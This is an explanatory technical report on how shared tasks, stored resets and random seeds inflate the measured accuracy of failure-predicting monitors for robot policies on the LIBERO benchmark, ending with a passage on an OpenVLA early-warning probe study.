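# How Shared Tasks, Resets and Random Seeds Inflate the Measured Accuracy of Failure Predictors

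## How failure predictors are fitted and tested

A failure predictor, or monitor, is a model that observes another system's attempt at a task and scores how likely the attempt is to fail. The observed system, called the policy, chooses the actions. It may be the controller of a robot arm or a language-model agent repairing software. The need for a monitor is clearest with robots, because they fail often and can break things when they do. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on monitors for general-purpose robot policies, reports that recent policies reached success rates as high as 80 to 90% on tasks they had trained on, but only 30 to 60% on new ones. A timely alarm would let the robot stop, back up or call a person.

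To test a monitor, researchers run the policy many times, note which attempts failed, and check whether the monitor gave those attempts higher scores. A monitor fitted on runs of the same task, perhaps with the objects in the same places, can do well on this test by recognising the situation, without detecting anything about how the current attempt is going. Whether a test allows this depends on how researchers collect, number and divide the runs.

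### One run from start to finish

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulated benchmark of 130 household tasks for a robot arm, which many robot studies now use. It defines a task as a pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is a distribution of starting states and g is a goal predicate, a function that returns 1 when the simulated world meets the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, one task in LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks also called LIBERO-Long, has the instruction "put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket". Its predicate returns 1 once both items are in the basket, and the simulation then ends.

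The experimenter picks this task and loads a reset, which is a starting state with set positions for the groceries, the basket and the arm. A policy then controls the arm. It could be, for example, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model (VLA) presented in *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). A VLA turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA is built on a language model, which Kim and colleagues trained to output actions as tokens. They divided the range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 bins and represented each bin with a token. The simulator carries out the action and renders a new image, and the loop repeats until the predicate turns to 1 or the steps run out. The settings in RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide to a robot-training library, allow 520 steps for this suite. The whole attempt is called a run, though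 papers also call it a rollout, episode or trajectory.

Meanwhile the monitor reads along. In the simpler of the two designs in *SAFE*, it takes at each step t the vector e_t of internal activations from the policy's final layer. A small network g turns the vector into one number, a sigmoid σ squashes that number to between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds it to a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

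The score after t steps therefore lies between 0 and t. After a run ends, the experimenters label the run y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded, without having to mark when it went wrong.

Fitting adjusts g on labelled runs. Each step adds t − s_t to the training loss if the run failed and s_t if it succeeded, so training pushes the total s_t towards its ceiling, t, in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. The loss also includes the opening steps, when the arm has barely moved and nothing has gone wrong yet. Training can lower the loss on those steps by using any cue that correlates with failure in the training runs, such as the identity of a hard task.

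To test a monitor, researchers have it score runs that were not used to fit it. For its LIBERO experiments, *SAFE* randomly sets aside three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks as unseen and splits the runs from the other seven between fitting and validation.

The unit of analysis is what counts as one case in the final score, and it can be the step, the run, the reset or the task. One full pass over LIBERO-10 contains up to 260,000 steps, but only 500 runs from 500 resets, and 10 tasks. Neighbouring steps of a run show almost the same picture, so the step count overstates the amount of independent evidence. A claim about new tasks rests on at most ten cases, or three if the experimenters hold out three tasks, however many steps those tasks contain.

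### LIBERO's stored resets

LIBERO ships a file of starting states for each task, and the standard evaluation reloads them instead of drawing new object positions for every run. According to RLinf, each task has about 50 states, so a suite of ten tasks has about 500. A task number and a state number identify each run. Reloading state 12 of task 3 puts every object back where it started, though small differences are possible. The *LIBERO* guide from LeRobot, another robotics library, describes a faster "soft" reset whose results are not bit-identical to those of the full reset after the objects settle.

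In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues examined the files to see how much the fifty states differ. Each state is a flat list of numbers holding the clock time, the positions and the velocities. The velocities are all zero, so the states differ in where things are placed. In LIBERO-Long, the target object's position spans 4.9 cm on average, nearly the full side of the 5 cm square specified in the task files. In LIBERO-Object, a suite with a different grocery item in each task, the span is between 0 and 1.9 cm. Six of its ten tasks put the target at the same point in every state, though the basket's position still varies a little.

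Allada and colleagues tested whether a controller could exploit this on one of those six tasks. Their controller received no image. It looked up the average stored positions by task number and reached for them, and it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs. When they redrew the target's position from the full declared square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. Fifty resets can therefore cover far fewer than fifty distinct situations. However, the test covers only one task, and they do not show that any trained policy uses the shortcut.

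### Four kinds of seed

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that running the program again repeats them. Work on failure predictors involves four seeds, and papers often write just "seed" without specifying which.

| Seed | What it fixes | What a new value produces |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Which objects load and where they start, unless a stored state overrides the positions | New starting situations |
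| Policy sampling | The random draws by which the policy picks its actions | New behaviour from the same start, if the policy samples at all |
| Monitor training | The monitor's initial weights and the order of its training data | A new monitor fitted to the same runs |
| Data split | Which runs or tasks go into fitting and which into testing | A new division of the same runs |

The first row is based on *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*, from the manual for ManiSkill, another simulator. ManiSkill environments use randomness when they load objects and textures, and again when they place them.

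"Averaged over three seeds" can describe very different amounts of evidence. In *SAFE*, the three seeds are three divisions of the tasks into seen and unseen. In another study, they might be three retrainings of a monitor from different initial weights. Both procedures show how much the result depends on chance in the split or the fitting, but neither adds robot runs, resets or tasks. Liu and colleagues use seeds 100, 200 and 300 to repeat the training of the policy itself, which produces three different policies.

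OpenVLA's evaluation is a less obvious case of repeated initial states. Kim and colleagues ran 1,500 trials per suite, 500 under each of three seeds, using the initial states supplied with LIBERO. According to the instructions in the OpenVLA code repository, each set of 500 covers ten tasks with fifty runs each. LIBERO stores about fifty initial states per task, so all three sets appear to have used the same 500.

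The robot probably did little differently the second time, because standard OpenVLA use looks deterministic. The example call on OpenVLA's model card switches sampling off, so the network always outputs its most probable token. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks* also switches sampling off for ordinary fine-tuned copies of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the model, and turns it on only for copies trained further by reinforcement learning. In a public copy of OpenVLA's evaluation code, the file *libero_utils.py* fixes the environment seed at 0, and a programmer comments there that this seed seems to affect object positions even when the initial state is fixed. A companion file, *robot utils*, passes the user's seed to the random generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch, which have little effect once sampling is off. Small numerical differences between GPUs remain.

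The published error bars nonetheless match what 1,500 independent trials would give. Kim and colleagues report 84.7% success on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.9 points for n = 1,500 and 1.6 points for n = 500. By contrast, if a policy draws random noise to generate its actions, a new seed can produce a different run from the same starting state. The LeRobot guide reports that success varies by a few percent across evaluation seeds and recommends averaging over three.

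### Scores, alarms and lead time

The most common measure of a monitor's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counted as half. For example, if two runs failed with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three succeeded with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in four of them, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk of failure.

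AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on the top of the list. One standard way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the highest score, record the precision at each failure, and average those values. Precision is the share of failures among the runs so far. In the example, the first failure is ranked first (1/1) and the second is ranked fourth (2/4), so the average is 0.75. A random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the share of failures among all runs, as Mahato and Ren (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, which in the example is 2/5, or 0.4.

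If we replace each success with ten that have the same score, AUROC stays at 0.67, because each failure still scores higher than the same fraction of successes. The second failure drops to 22nd place, its precision falls to 2/22, and AUPRC falls to 0.55, while the chance level falls to 2/32, or 0.06. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the share of positives. This matters most when each step is scored separately, since the steps just before a failure are a small part of any run.

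Neither measure determines when to intervene, so the monitor also needs an alarm threshold. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give the predictor only the run up to the current step, as a robot would have it, and define the detection time as the step at which the predictor first raises a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the example catches one failure, misses the other and raises one false alarm, on the successful run that scored 0.6.

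The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per run. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of steps, a successful run of 300 steps will contain three flagged steps on average. If flags were independent across steps, 95% of such runs would contain at least one. In practice, flagged steps cluster, which lowers that percentage, but the rate per run can still be many times the rate per step.

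Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. If the alarm sounds at step 180 and the soup can falls at step 240, the lead time is 60 steps. That is about ten seconds at the rate Kim and colleagues measured on a consumer graphics card, about six actions per second. Computing lead time requires a record of when the failure happened, so a single label for the whole run is not enough.

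Conformal calibration sets the threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. For example, the threshold could be the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the twenty is equally probable, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, so the false-alarm rate per run is at most 5%. *SAFE* and Römer and colleagues use a threshold that changes during the run. At each step it is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user picks. The guarantee covers only successful runs, so it does not limit missed failures, and an alarm at α = 5% does not mean that failure is 95% likely. It also fails to hold when new runs are not exchangeable with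 the calibration runs, for instance because they come from another task. *SAFE* sets its thresholds using seen tasks, so the stated false-alarm rate is not guaranteed on unseen tasks.

### Separability and prediction

A high score can support a claim of separability or of prediction. Separability means that a monitor can distinguish failing from non-failing cases in the recorded data, under the study's split. Prediction means that a monitor fixed in advance ranks or flags failures in independent runs, using only information available at the time. Mahato and Ren claim only separability for their own OpenVLA monitor, whose fitting and test runs share tasks, resets and a seed. That is still a real finding, since it shows that the recorded activations contain something correlated with failure. An operator deciding whether to trust an alarm in a future run needs prediction, and a claim of prediction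 has three requirements.

The test cases must be independent of the fitting cases in the unit that the claim is about. For example, if the claim is that the predictor works on new arrangements of objects, a second run from a reset used in fitting does not count as a new case. This is especially true when the policy is deterministic, because the second run may nearly repeat the first.

The monitor must also be fixed before the test, including its weights and any choice someone could make by looking at the results, such as which layer to read, where to put the threshold, or how many steps before a failure count as positive. *SAFE* uses validation runs from seen tasks to choose how to combine the policy's activations and to tune the monitor. It also reports its seen-task score on those same runs, so that score reflects some selection. It does not use the runs from unseen tasks for tuning.

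Finally, a prediction must not use information from later in the run. In LIBERO, the easiest way to break this rule is to use run length. A successful run ends when the predicate turns to 1, while a failed run continues to the step limit, so ranking runs by their total number of steps gives an AUROC close to 1 without any observation of the robot. The same information enters a score when an analyst divides the step number by the run's final length, or reads a running total at the end of each run, when failed runs have had more steps in which to accumulate score. Comparing all runs at the same step removes this advantage, provided the analyst states how they handled successful runs that had already finished by then.

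## Why sharing tasks, resets and seeds raises the score

Run length directly reveals a run's outcome, while the task and reset only indicate how likely failure is, because some are harder than others. A monitor that recognises a hard task or reset can give the run a high failure score before the robot has done anything wrong.

### Task, reset and chance

Suppose a policy starts many times from reset r of task t, with fresh randomness each time, and let p_tr be the share of those runs that fail. Let p_t be the average of p_tr over the task's resets, and p the average over all tasks. The outcome Y of one run, 1 for failure and 0 for success, is then a sum:

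Y = p + (p_t − p) + (p_tr − p_t) + (Y − p_tr)

After the overall failure rate p come the task part (how much harder this task is than the average task), the reset part (how much harder this start is than the task's average start) and run-to-run chance. These three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(Y) = Var(p_t) + E[Var(p_tr | t)] + E[p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the two-part version for language-model benchmarks. One part comes from questions differing in difficulty, and the other from the model answering the same question differently each time.

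In an invented example, every reset is either hard, with a 90% failure rate, or easy, with a 10% rate. Two tasks have the same number of runs. Three quarters of the resets are hard in task A and one quarter in task B, so half of all resets are hard. Task A fails 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, task B fails 30% of the time, and the overall rate is 50%. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from the task, 0.12 from the reset and 0.09 from chance. The task and reset, which are fixed before the arm moves, therefore account for 64% of the variance. A monitor needs information about the other 36% to separate a failing run from a successful one that began in the same state.

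The effect of resets can be very large. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran a VLA called π0.5 on one LIBERO-10 task. It failed all 25 runs on one range of consecutive seeds, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 on the neighbouring ranges. At the neighbouring ranges' combined failure rate of 14%, 25 failures in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻²¹. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of 25 runs on the same seeds where π0.5 always failed. The difficulty therefore depends on both the policy and the reset, so a monitor that has learned which resets are hard for one policy may be wrong about another.

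In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two language-model agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The share of variance that lies between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the agent and the difficulty level.

### How a monitor picks up difficulty

The policy receives the task in its instruction and the layout in its first camera image, so its activations can encode both. Grant and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) on the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, and these identified the task with 97.7 to 100% accuracy. Another probe on the same policy predicted success with an AUC of 0.97, but some of that score could come from task identity.

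A monitor can exploit this without any special memory. A probe typically takes thousands of activations as input, while a LIBERO task has about fifty resets. If the activation vectors of the fifty starts are linearly independent, some linear function gives each start the score that best fits its past outcomes. Ordinary fitting can find a function close to that one, particularly when the loss covers the opening steps, as it does in *SAFE*.

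A monitor can also infer how difficult a task is without having seen it before. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a language model's activations after it had read a question but before it had produced any tokens. Linear probes on those activations predicted whether the answer would be correct, and probes fitted on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports similar probes that beat baselines built on text length and word frequencies, though they predicted the model's own success rate less well as its reasoning effort went up. These probes give their score before the model has made any mistake. Since part of the signal carries over to new questions, a monitor tested on held-out tasks can't rely on memorised ones but can still infer something about difficulty.

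Medical researchers met the same problem earlier, with patients in place of resets. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If ten recordings of each person are divided at random between fitting and test data, the classifier is right 100% of the time, because it has already seen each person's speed and no two people share one. If all recordings of the tested person are kept out of the fitting data, accuracy falls to roughly 50%, because the classifier has learned to recognise people rather than the disease.

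### What reset memory alone can score

In the earlier example of hard and easy resets, a monitor could use the current run only to identify its reset. It would store the outcome of one earlier run from each reset, then output 1 if the stored run from the same reset failed and 0 if it succeeded.

Hard and easy resets are equally common, so a failed test run comes from a hard reset with probability 0.9 and from an easy one with probability 0.1. The stored run from a hard reset failed with probability 0.9, and from an easy one with probability 0.1. The chance that a failed test run gets a score of 1 is therefore

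0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By symmetry, a successful test run gets a score of 1 with probability 0.18. In a random pair of one failure and one success, the failure scores higher with probability 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.6724. The two tie with probability 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.2952. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.6724 + 0.2952/2 = 0.82.

With many stored runs per reset, the monitor can separate hard resets from easy ones without error. A failure then gets the high score with probability 0.9 and a success with probability 0.1, so AUROC is 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90. With only three stored runs per reset, scoring by the number that failed still gives 0.89. No score that depends on the reset alone can exceed 0.90 in expectation, because outcomes within a reset vary by chance.

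The monitor has nothing stored for new resets. If a reset's appearance is unrelated to its difficulty, failures and successes get scores from the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.50.

Whether 0.90 or 0.50 is the right figure depends on the use. Saeb and colleagues note that a model meant to follow one patient over time may reasonably learn from that patient's earlier records. Similarly, a monitor for a factory cell where parts always arrive in the same fifty positions may use past records of each position. The 0.90 would accurately measure how well the monitor ranks runs in that cell, though the monitor still could not distinguish between two runs from the same position. The score is inflated when it is used as evidence of how well the monitor would perform on positions it has no records of.

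### From neighbouring steps to new tasks

Researchers can vary how much the fitting and test data have in common. The table gives the AUROC that a monitor would get in the invented case if it only looked up past outcomes.

| What a test case shares with the fitting data | Parts of the outcome that carry over | AUROC from lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Other steps of the same run | Task, reset and chance | 1.00 |
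| An exact copy of the run | Task, reset and chance | 1.00 |
| The reset, with new policy sampling | Task and reset | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| The task, with new resets | Task | 0.70 |
| Neither task nor reset | None | 0.50 |

If an analyst pools the steps from all runs and divides them at random, almost every test step has a near-identical neighbour from the same run in the fitting data. When each step is labelled with its run's outcome, the monitor can copy the neighbour's label. It then gets right even the part of the outcome that is due to chance, and so scores above the 0.90 ceiling without any ability to predict. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends a grouped split for such data, which puts all rows from one source on the same side of the split.

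Grouping by run works only if runs with different numbers are actually different. Suppose a researcher collects 100 runs, then collects them again from the same stored states, with a deterministic policy or the same sampling seed. Run 17 goes into the fitting data and its copy, run 117, goes into the test data. The split keeps each run number on one side, but the fitting data already contains the images, actions and outcome of run 117. Mahato and Ren write that grouping by episode "cannot fix a second run that recreates the same episode", and that a valid split has to hold out reset identities or seeds.

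If the policy starts from the same reset but draws new random numbers, the second run can end differently, and lookup's score falls to between 0.82 and 0.90. Grouping by reset removes this advantage, provided that the resets really differ. In the six LIBERO-Object tasks where Allada and colleagues found the target at the same point in every stored state, holding out states 40 to 49 still leaves that target position in the fitting data, because states 0 to 39 share it. Grant and colleagues attribute the 25 failures of π0.5 to brittleness around one layout of object coordinates. If they are right, those 25 seeds amount to roughly one situation, and dividing them randomly between fitting and testing would leak information even though the seed numbers differ. Analysts should therefore compare the stored positions as well as the state and seed numbers.

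**The same task with new resets.** A monitor that reads the instruction can still use the fact that task A fails 70% of the time and task B 30%. A failure comes from task A with probability 0.7 and a success with probability 0.3, so scoring runs by task alone gives an AUROC of 0.49 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.70. The AUROC is higher when the tasks' failure rates differ more. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 0.945 for a difficulty score that never uses the current run. Only holding out whole tasks, or comparing runs within one task, removes the task's past record from the score.

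The number of resets also affects the inflation. Saeb and colleagues simulated patients whose data mixed an effect of disease with random differences between people. With few people, larger personal differences sharply raised the error when the data were split by person, but not when the records were split at random, because the classifier had then trained on data from nearly everyone. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, since individuals became harder to tell apart, but it remained at 32 people, the largest number they tried. By analogy, a robot study with twenty resets per task should show more inflation than one with thousands, other things being equal.

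To test directly for this kind of recognition, the analyst gives each reset a random label, the same for all its runs, then refits and retests the monitor under the original split. These labels are unrelated to failure, so an AUROC that stays above 0.5 over many such shuffles must come from recognising resets. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes the equivalent test on movement recordings, with labels shuffled by child. The test confirmed that classifiers fitted on randomly divided recordings were using the children's identity. Such classifiers also identified which child a recording came from with perfect accuracy.

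A stricter split corrects the score but does not improve the monitor. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, M. A. Little argues that splitting by subject leaves an important problem unfixed. For failure predictors, one such problem is that a monitor fitted on fifty resets may still have learned to recognise those fifty. Testing on held-out resets only shows how little this helps on others, and improving the monitor requires training it on more varied runs.

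### What weakens the copy

A second run can fall anywhere between an exact copy of the first and an independent run from the same reset. Suppose it copies the first run's outcome in a fraction q of cases and is independent otherwise. The monitor with one stored run per reset then has an AUROC of 0.82 + 0.18q, which is 0.91 when half the outcomes are copied and 1.00 when all of them are.

The value of q depends first on whether the policy samples its actions. Many recent VLAs generate actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement step by step. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows one such policy both succeeding and failing in the same scenario when only the noise changes. The differences start small and grow, because each action changes what the policy observes next. *SkillWeaver*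 (2026) identifies contact physics as another source of variation between evaluations of the same policy.

*Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports that a policy can also diverge under the same seed on different GPU models, because the simulator's renderer does not produce bit-identical images on them. The paper evaluated each policy four times, with two seeds on each of two GPUs. Average success varied by about 1 to 1.5 points on LIBERO and by several points on RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. A stable average is weak evidence that individual runs repeat, because some runs can flip from success to failure while others flip the other way, leaving the average almost unchanged.

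Even with sampling switched off, a repeated run may not be identical, because rounding can reverse the order of the two most probable tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these reversals to changes in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and finds that 32-bit precision nearly eliminates them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a server may process the same request in a different batch each time, and that one changed token can change everything after it.

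How often this happens varies widely, even within one study. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tests tool-using agents with sampling off, 80 of 180 pairs of outputs diverged, 43 of them from the first step. Yet one complete rerun under a different graphics driver reproduced all 80 of its trajectories exactly. Researchers therefore have to measure q by running some resets twice and comparing the actions. A logged seed is not enough because, as Krishnamachari points out, it fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the program's result.

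*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) reports that policies that learn by imitation can also be extremely sensitive to initial conditions, and that even deterministic ones can behave unpredictably after minor changes. If a difference too small to notice decides the outcome, the stored reset number is less useful for predicting it, and chance accounts for some of the variation that reset difficulty would otherwise have explained.

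Noise of this kind lowers the score from lookup towards 0.82 in the invented example, or towards 0.90 with many stored runs. The score stays above 0.50 as long as hard resets remain harder than easy ones.

### Bias and false precision

Overlap between fitting and test data biases the score upward. More test runs from the same resets do not remove this bias; they only estimate the inflated score more precisely. Sharing also makes the test cases dependent on one another, which does not change the expected score but makes the confidence interval too narrow.

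*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) isolated the second problem in a simulation of health monitoring. Each of 20, 40 or 80 participants contributed 8 to 30 similar stretches of data, and the data had no relation to the diagnosis. No participant appeared in both fitting and test data, so the mean AUROC was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.53. But a significance test that counted every stretch as independent gave a false positive in 70 to 80% of repetitions, instead of the intended 5%. Adding participants did not reduce this rate.

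Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network run, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. The steps of a robot run are likewise one unit observed many times.

The size of the effect on an average follows from a variance formula in Mustahsan and colleagues. For n groups of m cases each, with variance σ_b² between groups and σ_w² within them, the variance of the overall mean is

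σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Write σ² for the total variance and r for the intraclass correlation σ_b²/σ². The formula becomes

(σ²/nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in front is the variance for nm independent cases. Dependence multiplies this variance by the term in brackets, called the design effect. With 30,000 steps in 100 runs, m is 300. If r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the effective number of cases is 30,000/150.5, or about 199. An interval that treats all 30,000 steps as independent would be about twelve times too narrow. Recording twice as many steps per run would raise the effective number of cases only from 199.3 to 199.7.

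The same arithmetic applies one level up. In the invented case, 64% of the variance lies between resets, so 100 runs, ten from each of ten resets, have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. They estimate the failure rate over new resets about as precisely as 15 independent runs would.

Mustahsan and colleagues also report a standard error computed from the total number of trials, as if all were independent. With 64 trials per question and r = 0.5, that standard error is too small by a factor of √32.5, or 5.7, for any claim about new questions.

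The design effect formula applies to means, but AUROC is an average over all pairs of one failure and one success, so analysts usually resample whole groups instead. To put an interval on a step-level AUROC from 100 runs, the analyst draws 100 runs with replacement, keeps all the steps of each, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several runs share a reset, the analyst draws resets instead of runs. For a claim about new tasks, the analyst draws tasks. Three held-out tasks allow only ten different resamples, too few for a meaningful interval.

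Even resampling whole groups can give intervals that are too narrow. In Alve's simulation, intervals from resampling participants still excluded chance in 10 to 17% of repetitions, because they leave out the variation from fitting the model. Shuffling the labels by participant and repeating the entire analysis each time lowered the rate to between 2.5 and 10%. No resampling of the test data corrects for overlap between training and test data. In the invented case, an interval from resampling whole resets would be suitably wide but would still centre on 0.82, although the same monitor scores 0.50 on resets absent from its training data.

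## Claiming separability only: the OpenVLA early-warning study

When fitting and test runs share their resets, researchers can either collect new runs or keep the score and claim less for it. Mahato and Ren chose the second option in their study of OpenVLA, which they posted in June 2026 and revised in August. They report an AUROC of 0.972 for a probe that uses the policy's activations to pick out the steps shortly before a failure, and they present this as separability, not prediction.

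### Runs, labels and monitors

Mahato and Ren used the OpenVLA checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-10 and left its weights frozen. They ran five of the ten tasks (0 to 4) under four conditions, with 20 runs per task, or 100 per condition, all under seed 7. In the clean condition, the policy received the normal camera image. In the other three, the image was altered first. Occlusion added a black rectangle, camera jitter shifted the picture and blacked out the exposed edge, and colour shift rescaled the red, green and blue channels. All three used a strength of 0.35, which for occlusion means a rectangle 0.35 times as high and as wide as the image, or about 12% of the image's area. The simulator's physics and success rule stayed the same.

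Runs with the same task and run number started from the same stored state in every condition, in both fitting and testing. This helps when comparing success rates, because differences in layout cannot explain why one condition fails more than another. It also means that the monitor was tested only on resets already used in fitting.

At each step Mahato and Ren recorded one activation vector from a single layer of OpenVLA's language model. It was the input to the last matrix of the layer's feedforward block, taken as the network produced the final token of the action. The label for step t depends on τ, the step at which the logger places the failure:

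y_t = 1 if 0 ≤ τ − t ≤ K, and 0 otherwise

K is the length of the warning window. The logger sets τ to the step of the first wrong-object grasp, drop or stall in a failed run. If it detects none of these, τ is the last step before the timeout.

They fitted two linear monitors on the occluded runs. For the first, the mean-difference direction, they averaged the activations within each run, then subtracted the mean of the successful runs from the mean of the failed ones. A step's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. The second monitor is a logistic probe, which learns one weight per activation from the step labels. Its negative examples were all steps of successful runs and, in failed runs, the steps more than 3K before the failure. They left out the steps between the negative and positive examples as ambiguous.

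The study used action disagreement as a baseline. This method measures how much the policy's actions vary across several slightly shifted copies of the same image, without using any activations.

### Scores under occlusion

The policy succeeded in 57 of 100 clean runs and 17 of 100 occluded runs. The table gives the monitors' scores on steps from the failed occluded runs.

| Monitor | Measure | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
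|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Logistic probe | AUPRC | 0.229 | 0.092 | 0.352 |
| Mean-difference direction | AUROC | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |
| Mean-difference direction | AUPRC | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

Action disagreement had an AUROC of 0.496, which is chance level.

The layer-16 probe's high AUROC is consistent with its much lower AUPRC because so few steps are positive. In a failed run of 520 steps, a 15-step window contains 16 positive steps, counting the failure itself, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.03. An AUROC of 0.972 means that on average 2.8% of the negative steps rank above a positive one. That is about 14 steps in such a run, nearly as many as there are positives. The probe is therefore far better than chance, but most of the steps it ranks highly can still lie outside the window.

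These scores include only failed runs, so they measure how well the probe picks out the last moments of such a run. An operator watching a robot does not know in advance which runs will fail. The logger also discards a drop or stall if the robot later succeeds, so two identical drops can get different labels depending on what happens hundreds of steps afterwards.

The comparison with action disagreement is also weaker evidence than the gap from 0.496 to 0.972 suggests. Action disagreement isn't fitted to data, so it couldn't benefit from resets shared between fitting and testing. A fairer baseline would be a probe fitted on the same runs with a simpler input, such as the raw image or the step number.

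### What else the probe could be reading

Mahato and Ren write that the probe may be detecting a familiar reset, the visual shift, or neighbouring frames rather than a general signal of failure. They later add task progress as a fourth possibility.

Recognising the reset alone would help the probe little, because it would raise or lower the scores of a whole run, and the test compares steps near the failure with earlier ones. The probe would also have to recognise the stage of the run, which it could do if the test run repeats a fitting run. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. They had to switch on random sampling to get different continuations from a saved state, because ordinary decoding would have reproduced the recorded outcome. In Mahato and Ren's runs, the image alterations are repeatable too, since they depend only on the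 seed, task, run number and step number. If the policy used ordinary decoding, an occluded test run may be almost identical to an occluded fitting run. The probe could then score well by giving high scores to frames it had already seen just before a failure.

Some results in the paper's appendix are relevant to memorisation, although Mahato and Ren did not collect them to test for it. In one set of occluded runs, each warning briefly replaced the policy's action with a dummy action, so those runs could no longer follow the fitting runs step for step. The layer-16 probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815. When a warning made the robot repeat its previous action instead, the AUROC was 0.740. A probe that had memorised trajectories would lose accuracy in this way, but so might a sound one, because the interruptions put the robot in situations absent from the fitting runs and can change when the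 logger records a failure.

If every failed run timed out at step 520, the positive steps would always be 505 to 520, and ranking steps by task progress (the step number) alone would give an AUROC of 1. The logged failures do seem to come late. Under occlusion, warnings from the mean-difference direction had lead times of 372 to 444 steps when the robot paused or repeated an action, which is possible only if the failure usually comes well into the run.

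Probes can estimate how far a task has progressed. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to the activations of π0.5 to estimate how much of the run remained. It explained 95% of the variance in demonstration data. The estimate barely changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, so it probably depended on the stage of the movement shown in the image. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports that a VLA's activations still contain information about progress when its actions fail.

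Progress is an incomplete explanation for OpenVLA, however. As Rogers and colleagues note, the policy receives only the current image and the instruction, so it has no step counter. They describe a run in which the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207. In a run like that, the last 15 images would look much like the hundreds before them, so progress could not distinguish them. The altered images might reveal the step number. If the black rectangle's position changes with the step number, it indicates the step even when nothing in the scene moves, and a repeated run shows the rectangle in the same positions at the same steps.

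Every step in the main test has a rectangle in its image, so the rectangle's presence alone cannot separate late steps from early ones. But a rectangle over the gripper hides more than one over an empty part of the table, so the probe may respond to how degraded the view is. A degraded view would often go together with failure in these runs, but might not elsewhere.

### Camera jitter and colour shift

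To test whether the layer-16 monitors responded only to the black rectangle placed over the scene, Mahato and Ren applied them without refitting to the runs with camera jitter, whose images contain no rectangle. On the failed runs, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.689 and an AUPRC of 0.062. A probe that responded only to the rectangle should have had an AUROC of about 0.5.

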